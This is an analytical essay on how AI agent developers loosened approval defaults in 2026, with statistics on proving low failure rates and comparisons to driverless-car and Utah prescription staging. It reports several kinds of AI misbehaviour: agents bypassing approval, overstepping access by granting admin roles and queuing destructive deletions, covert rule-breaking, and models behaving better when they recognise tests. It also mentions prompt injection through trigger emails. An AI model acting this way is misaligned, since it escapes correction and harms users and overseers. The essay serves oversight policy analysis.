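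*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes different settings for the company's own employees, with Auto-review turned on and full access unavailable. Codex can reach a list of expected websites, cannot reach certain others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also logs what users asked for, what the agent did and who or what approved it. An OpenAI employee probably sees fewer prompts than an ordinary customer but has less freedom to remove the limits. OpenAI's internal settings may well be stricter than its customers' settings, judged by whether anything could still stop a harmful action.

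### Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Cursor has made its automatic reviewer the default for new users, while existing users have to turn it on. Gomes and McPeak give no reason for the difference. The reviewer is presumably equally good for both groups, so Cursor probably didn't want to change how the product behaved for people who were used to it. The default applies only to agents that run on the user's own computer through the desktop app.

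Cursor lets its users choose among models from several developers, but Gomes and McPeak explain the default only in terms of the reviewer and the action under review. They wanted a small model as the reviewer because it has to answer before each reviewed action can run. They also found that less reasoning didn't always make a model faster, since a model that had trouble interpreting a command could take longer and give a worse answer.

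GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has gone less far with its Copilot agents. In October 2026, it made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot's command-line tool, its app and VS Code (GitHub, 2026). A language model reviews each permission request, approves those it judges clearly safe and sends the rest to the user. By contrast, when the reviewer in Claude Code or Cursor objects to an action, it usually blocks the action and the agent looks for another way.

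GitHub's approach keeps the person involved in doubtful cases but interrupts them more often. Users have to select assisted permissions themselves unless an administrator has made that mode the default. Administrators can also forbid the mode that allows everything while keeping assisted permissions available. If company policy rules out the chosen default, the session starts with manual approval, which is also Claude Code's fallback.

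### Agents that browse and use personal accounts

An agent that works in a browser or an email account can take actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message to the wrong person, and its users are less likely to be programmers. Anthropic says its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, has three modes: Claude pauses for approval before each action, has each action checked automatically and asks when necessary, or works with no checks. The automatic check is the default in the side panel of Cowork, Anthropic's office-work product.

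An automatic safety check can approve a purchase that the user might not want. Suppose a user asks the agent to book a flight, and it picks a non-refundable ticket that leaves at six in the morning. A reviewer could reasonably allow the booking because it isn't unsafe in the way that sending a password to a stranger would be, but the user might still have wanted a say. For actions like this, asking for confirmation is mostly useful for learning the user's preference, and even a better reviewer can't do this as well as asking.

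OpenAI's ChatGPT Work carries out tasks in a browser that OpenAI hosts. In August 2026, it became able to use some websites that require a login, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. The user enters the password, which the model never sees, but the browser may stay signed in for later tasks. One login can therefore give the agent wider access for weeks, which wouldn't show up in a count of prompts.

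Subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans can also have a new Gmail message or Slack post start a task. If the task includes an action that requires approval, ChatGPT waits until the user has reviewed it. The pause is particularly valuable here because the user may be asleep when the task begins, and a stranger may have written the email. Someone could put hostile instructions in a message because it will start an agent.

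OpenAI also lets users set permissions separately for each connected account, so someone can be stricter with a work mailbox than a personal one. Before some actions, ChatGPT may show a card that describes the app and the agent's proposed action.

Codex can operate programs on the user's computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Even with Auto-review on, requests to control an app go directly to the user, although the automatic reviewer can approve a visit to a new website. OpenAI turned app control off by default for Enterprise customers on Windows, who must contact their account representative to get it. As with Claude Code, the default can depend more on the type of customer than on the model.

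Even under identical settings, models can differ in how inclined they are to respect a request for approval. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval. Anthropic published that card in September 2026, and by the end of the month auto mode had become the default on every plan. The two decisions needn't conflict, because the default covers many other models, but it is hard to argue that Anthropic widened the default because models had become more respectful of approval.

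### Why the defaults loosened

Developers might have loosened their defaults because the acting models became safer, because the reviewing models became good enough, or because users and customers wanted fewer interruptions. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

Safer model behavior does not seem to be the main cause of the defaults, because the same model got different defaults on different plans. In late August 2026, a new Opus 5 session started in auto mode for Pro users and in Manual for Enterprise users, unless they had chosen otherwise, even though the agent was equally likely to make a mistake in both cases.

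A developer could also drop the reviewer if it trusted the acting model enough. In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on recent Claude models almost never succeeded, even with no checks. Yet Anthropic reserves the mode without checks for isolated environments, and none of these four coding agents runs by default with no sandbox, no reviewer and no prompts.

Incidents among Anthropic's own staff suggest it has good reason to keep the reviewer. When an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. In another incident, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode stopped both. Anthropic chose these examples to promote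 the product, so they are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, but they give no sign that the acting model had made review unnecessary.

The reviewer explains more of the August change. Anthropic justified the change by comparing its reviewer with people who answer permission prompts, and most of the evidence it published concerns that comparison. This was a lower standard than it may sound, because the people in its study caught so few dangerous commands. A reviewer could meet it by doing much better than an inattentive user while still missing dangerous commands that a careful user would catch.

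Developers' defaults depend on more than the reviewer's accuracy. OpenAI's reported detection rate for Auto-review looks roughly similar to Anthropic's, although the two companies tested different cases, yet OpenAI's customers still have to turn the feature on. Cursor gives the same reviewer to new users automatically and to existing users only on request.

Demand for fewer interruptions may explain why Anthropic changed its default first. Claude Code's Manual mode asks about most edits and commands, whereas the Codex sandbox lets routine work proceed without a prompt, so Claude Code's users had more to gain from a change. Complaints about interruptions also recur in Anthropic's announcements from October 2025 onwards, well before it offered auto mode.

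By August 2026 Anthropic was explicitly making a commercial case for auto mode. Its announcement cited about 25% more pull requests among auto mode users. The company stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the reviewer's work, which removed a reason to avoid auto mode. It also cited customers such as Gusto, a payroll company whose engineers had been moving towards skipping permission checks altogether. Since version 2.1.247, the permission prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so users who are tired of being asked can switch from the prompt itself.

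Commercial pressure doesn't explain everything either, since restoring Manual for scripts made the product less convenient. Large companies also got the new default last, although Anthropic could have advertised the 25% figure to them first. That delay is weak evidence either way, because administrators dislike surprises in security settings and waiting may have been good business.

The record best supports a combined explanation, in which developers changed the defaults because of demand and could defend the change because of the reviewer. Greater capability seems to have contributed mainly by increasing that demand. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Opus 5, running for hours. When an agent can work through the night, one unanswered prompt at midnight wastes the remaining hours. In the formula for the value of a prompt, this raises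 c, the burden of asking, and leaves p, the chance of harm, unchanged.

The acting model's safety may still explain why Anthropic excludes older models, but the company hasn't published its reasons. Its announcement also doesn't break down the reviewer's misses by acting model. That omission matters most to customers, because someone who upgrades from Opus 4.7 to a later model keeps the same permission mode and has no published figure for whether the agent and its reviewer now let more or fewer harmful actions through. The announcement also doesn't name a result that would make Anthropic restore manual approval. OpenAI calls Auto-review a safer default but doesn't explain why customers don't get it by default.

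## What evidence and which rules should govern loosening

Suppose the programmer's team must decide which of two agents may delete branches from the shared server without asking. One runs on a highly capable model released yesterday. The other runs on a mediocre model that has worked for the team for two years without a known mistake. The team could base its decision on capability, track record, whether a deletion can be reversed, or the safeguards that remain once the agent no longer has to ask.

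### Four criteria applied to two agents

The new model is more capable and will probably tell stale branches from live ones more accurately. But accuracy isn't evidence that an agent stays within what the programmer authorised, as the comparison of Mythos 5 with the less capable Opus 4.8 showed. A rule based on capability alone would also give the most freedom to whichever agent the team knows least about.

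The old model has the better track record, but if it never held a credential that could delete remote branches, its two clean years are no evidence of how it would use one. A rule based only on track record would also shut out every new model permanently, since an agent can't build up a record without doing the work. The team could let the new agent build one by proposing deletions that a person carries out, or by working on a copy of the server.

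A rule based on reversibility gives both agents the same permissions. Both may rename a branch without asking, but not delete one that nobody has backed up. The rule is easy to apply because the team only has to understand its own server. But it doesn't account for how often each agent goes wrong, and some actions are less reversible than they look. An agent that only reads files and visits websites changes nothing on the server, but if it sends a password to one of those websites, nobody can take it back.

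The remaining safeguards, backups and restricted credentials, are the same for both agents. The old agent has worked within those limits for two years, but the new one may be skilled enough to find a gap in them, as early versions of Mythos Preview did in theirs. The team should therefore test its safeguards with the new agent, even if they have held so far.

If the team has a backup that it knows how to restore, the choice of agent matters fairly little, and it is reasonable to pick the more accurate one. Without such a backup, the team depends on the agent's conduct and needs to know how well a clean record predicts it.

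### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its actions, and each action is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 actions without a failure. If one action fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000 actions.

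The failure rate the team needs to show depends on how much a mistake costs. In the earlier worked example, a prompt cost 20 cents and the user caught half of the harmful commands. Using those numbers, the table gives the failure rate below which a prompt is no longer worth its cost, and how long a clean record the team would need to show that the agent's rate is lower.

| Cost of one mistake | Break-even failure rate | Clean actions needed |
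|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 1,250 | 3,750 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 375,000 |

A busy team could collect the evidence for routine commands in a few weeks, but it probably never will for high-stakes ones. At 200 actions a day, 300,000 actions would take more than four years, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then. Checking each action for twelve seconds would take 1,000 hours.

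These figures also assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(d × n). At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's paid testers, the number of actions required rises from 300,000 to 2.2 million. A record that looks clean because users approved everything is very weak evidence, and the mediocre agent's two years without a *known* mistake could be such a record.

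The calculation is cautious in that it ignores everything else the team knows. An agent with 3,000 clean actions may fail only once in a million. A developer can also pool records from many customers. A thousand teams with 300 actions each reach 300,000 in a day or two. Pooling would require someone to check the actions properly and the teams to have similar tasks and access. Still, developers can gather this evidence far more easily than their customers can, which is a good reason for them to publish failure rates for each model.

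### Why a record may not carry over

The 3/n rule treats actions as draws from one unchanging source. That source changes when a new version of the model replaces the old one, even if the name is nearly the same, or when the same model gets new tools, a new harness or wider access.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Anthropic used the record of less capable models to assess Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company argued that Opus 4.6 and earlier models had been in use for some time without consistently defying instructions, which was some evidence that Mythos Preview wouldn't either. Anthropic admitted that this argument was weak. It has some value because successive models come from similar training, but Mythos Preview was far better at finding ways around obstacles, and the older models' record couldn't show how it would use that skill.

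Harder tasks cause the same problem within a single model. Reid and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording and tend to lose track of a task over longer contexts. An agent that has cleaned up a thousand small repositories may therefore behave differently in a large one. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes sloppy work that models oversell, and says such failures are probably more common and easier to see in work that is very difficult or hard to check. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that an agent's record on easily checked coding tasks will look better than its conduct elsewhere.

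The mediocre model's record supports dropping prompts for the tasks in that record, with the access it had at the time. After an upgrade, the record is still some evidence, but the team should restore some of the checks until the new version has done enough of the same work.

### When models recognise a test

A developer can build something like a track record for a new model before release by running it through thousands of test scenarios. The results are a good guide only if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use.

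In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the tests involved an agent using tools.

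AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found evidence that believing it was in a test reduced its covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

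The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident is consistent with that finding.

The AI Security Institute had earlier looked for sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, and found none. It called this encouraging, but warned that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotaged work only when confident of success.

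Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has criticised developers for drawing strong conclusions from such tests. It disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic reasoned that its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued harmful goals of its own. This reasoning fails if the model could have recognised the assessment and behaved well until it was over. Redwood doesn't consider this an emergency, because it thinks models at the level of Mythos Preview are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On that view, the risk is low because the models aren't yet capable enough, and the assessment is less reassuring than it appears.

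In its April risk document, Anthropic accepted that the model would sometimes misbehave to finish a difficult task, and that earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. But it did not believe that the model's ability to deceive rose "to the level of invalidating our evidence". Anthropic also conceded, as Transformer reports, that errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Three days after publishing the document, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

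In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion about this model but rejects the method as a general guarantee. He argues that a model could pass all the evaluations with a fairly simple strategy if it happened to settle on one during training and nobody noticed.

When the team decides whether to loosen oversight, good test results count for less than the same number of clean actions in real work. Test results count for more when the developer builds the tests from real sessions, as Anthropic did in its comparison of destructive actions, because the model then has fewer clues that it is being tested.

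### Removing the safety driver

Developers of driverless cars faced the problem of proving a very low failure rate years before developers of AI agents did. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

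California instead lets companies introduce self-driving vehicles in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and can take over, another for testing without a driver, and a third for offering the vehicles to the public. In April 2025, the department proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks before a company could move to the next stage.

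If nothing went wrong in 50,000 miles, the 3/n rule would exclude only failures more frequent than one in about 17,000 miles, which is far too weak to show anything about deaths. The threshold can screen out bad systems, but protecting the public has to depend mostly on what the regulator learns later and how quickly it can act.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows why that matters. In August 2023, another state regulator allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test cars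 with a safety driver, so it went back a stage.

Waymo, Google's sister company, has since accumulated a much longer record. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities. That is only about a fifth of the distance RAND calculated was needed, but serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference can be detected over fewer miles.

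Agent developers could use the same approach by counting milder failures, such as attempts to use a credential that the task didn't call for. These happen often enough to measure, but they are useful only if they rise and fall with the serious failures. A car's past record is also a better guide to its future performance than an agent's is, because driving in Phoenix changes little from year to year, while people keep giving agents new kinds of work.

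### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying staged loosening in medicine. Under a state programme that temporarily waives rules for AI companies, Doctronic's AI system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

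The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025 for 12 months, and the service launched in January 2026. A related agreement with Legion Health, which covers some psychiatric drugs, follows the same stages but adds pass marks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

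| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds. In April, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that each stage depends on safety in the previous one. Without a threshold, officials have to judge case by case what counts as safe. This lets them consider how serious each disagreement was, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the standard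 has slipped.

The stages are too small to rule out rare, serious errors. By the 3/n rule, if doctors found no harmful renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and if they found none among all 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24%. Legion can pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 4%, though most disagreements are presumably harmless. The limits on which drugs the AI can renew do more to protect patients from serious errors.

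In early results released in May, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In most of the rest, a second doctor thought the first had asked for more information unnecessarily. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. When the system declined to renew, doctors considered it overly cautious 31% of the time.

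Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% pass mark, but that may be a poor standard. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree only nine times in ten, an AI as good as either of them would fail. A better test would be whether the disagreements could have hurt anyone. The state collects this information, and about three months into the pilot Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk".

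The evidence also comes largely from the company. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and doctors who read one reasonable renewal after another may become complacent. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside team attacked the system and found potential weaknesses. The office still thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

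Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. Officials refused, saying a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answer was reasonable for the current stage, but it didn't address the board's fear about the stage when doctors would stop approving renewals. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

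Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. That could help patients, but the tuned system would not be quite the one the doctors reviewed, and the stages don't require the count of 250 to restart after such a change.

Meanwhile the programme is growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October 2026 four companies had pilots in the state and officials had asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. Doctronic's original 12 months ended that month, and its agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, who considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that approval of one use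 of AI quickly leads to much wider use.

Utah's stages would suit the team's new agent fairly well. A programmer could approve its first 250 deletions, review the next 1,000 while the backups still exist, and then check a sample. The second stage depends on the backups because a wrong deletion can't be reversed without them, whereas a doctor in Utah can still call a patient about a wrong renewal the next day.

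### What developers and their critics propose

Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action. In its study of agent autonomy, the company wrote that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic would prefer rules based on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

Anthropic sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on confirmation fatigue supports the first half of its advice. The second half, that people be "in a position to intervene", is harder to enforce. An inspector can easily see whether a product shows a prompt, whereas a user who has a stop button but is asleep while the agent works could count as "in a position to intervene". Such a rule would need a test, such as planting harmful actions and counting how many of them a person stops in time.

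In Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Anthropic says it expects to authorise them to do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers it a much larger step to give AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. For now, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. It also advises that pausing for confirmation is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The constitution therefore relies more on track record and reversibility than on capability, though it gives no measure of how much trust is enough.

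Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want agents such as Codex to become trustworthy enough to have the same permissions as employees. They write, "We do not live in that future today," but add in a footnote that it might arrive as soon as late 2026.

Treating agents like employees is less permissive than it sounds, because companies give permissions according to a person's role and experience. A brilliant new employee doesn't usually get the right to delete the customer database on the first day, and many companies require a second person to approve the most dangerous changes, however senior the first one is. Agents call for more caution than employees because a company may run a thousand copies that share the same flaw, and none of them can be held liable. Even cautious readers could accept much of the case for giving agents "the same permissions as employees" if that includes the same restrictions.

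Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the opposing position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe a scale of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code without human constraints. They argue that each step up the scale increases the risks to people by handing over more control, and that developers should stop short of the last one. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by checking the report against other warning systems.

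The example supports keeping a human decision before an irreversible act with enormous consequences. It is less useful for a coding agent's routine actions, where people catch few errors and a mistake may cost $500. The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title may suggest. An agent that works for hours inside a sandbox, under limits that people set and can change, isn't fully autonomous by this definition, even if it never shows a prompt.

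*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. If so, neither side can treat looser oversight as an automatic result of better models. Anthropic's advice and Mitchell and colleagues' argument are compatible for most everyday work. They conflict over whether a good enough record could ever justify removing the last human control. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it could not, while the developers leave the question open.

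### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal rule on the subject. Article 14 applies to systems, including agents, that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who can get credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A coding agent that cleans up branches wouldn't normally fall into this class.

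Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. These criteria don't include capability, and more autonomy calls for more oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it is closer to Anthropic's advice than to the rule Anthropic opposes. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers thus reserved mandatory confirmation for identifications, where an error can lead to an innocent person's arrest.

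The article also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, so a warning in the manual could satisfy a weak reading of the article while changing little. A stronger reading would require developers to show that overseers catch errors.

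Nobody will test either reading for some time, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for most uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, oversight of agents in Europe depends mainly on other laws and on what developers and employers choose to do.

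### Tighter controls on the strongest models

Developers tightened control over their strongest models in their own laboratories while reducing prompts for their customers. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to Axios. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

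OpenAI described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each move needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

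None of this involves a person approving each command. The halt system would be too slow to prevent a one-second deletion, but it could limit an incident that unfolds over hours, like the break-in at Hugging Face. The reviews resemble the stages in California and Utah, with staff as the first group exposed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that a model can fail to advance, although outsiders can't see what standard a model has to meet.

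In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Both companies responded to misbehaviour by reducing what their agents could access.

These decisions are evidence against a simple rule that more capable models need less oversight, because the most capable models got the strictest limits. They fit much better with a rule based on track record and safeguards, because a model still in training has no record in real use and the incidents had shown that the existing barriers sometimes failed.

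The new limits also weaken the evidence that later loosening would need. An agent tested without live internet access may find it easier to recognise the test, so its good behaviour there will prove less. Developers can make the imitation websites more realistic or replay real sessions, but at some point they have to give a new model real access to learn how it behaves. Starting with a few users, reversible tasks and narrow credentials limits the harm from a bad result.
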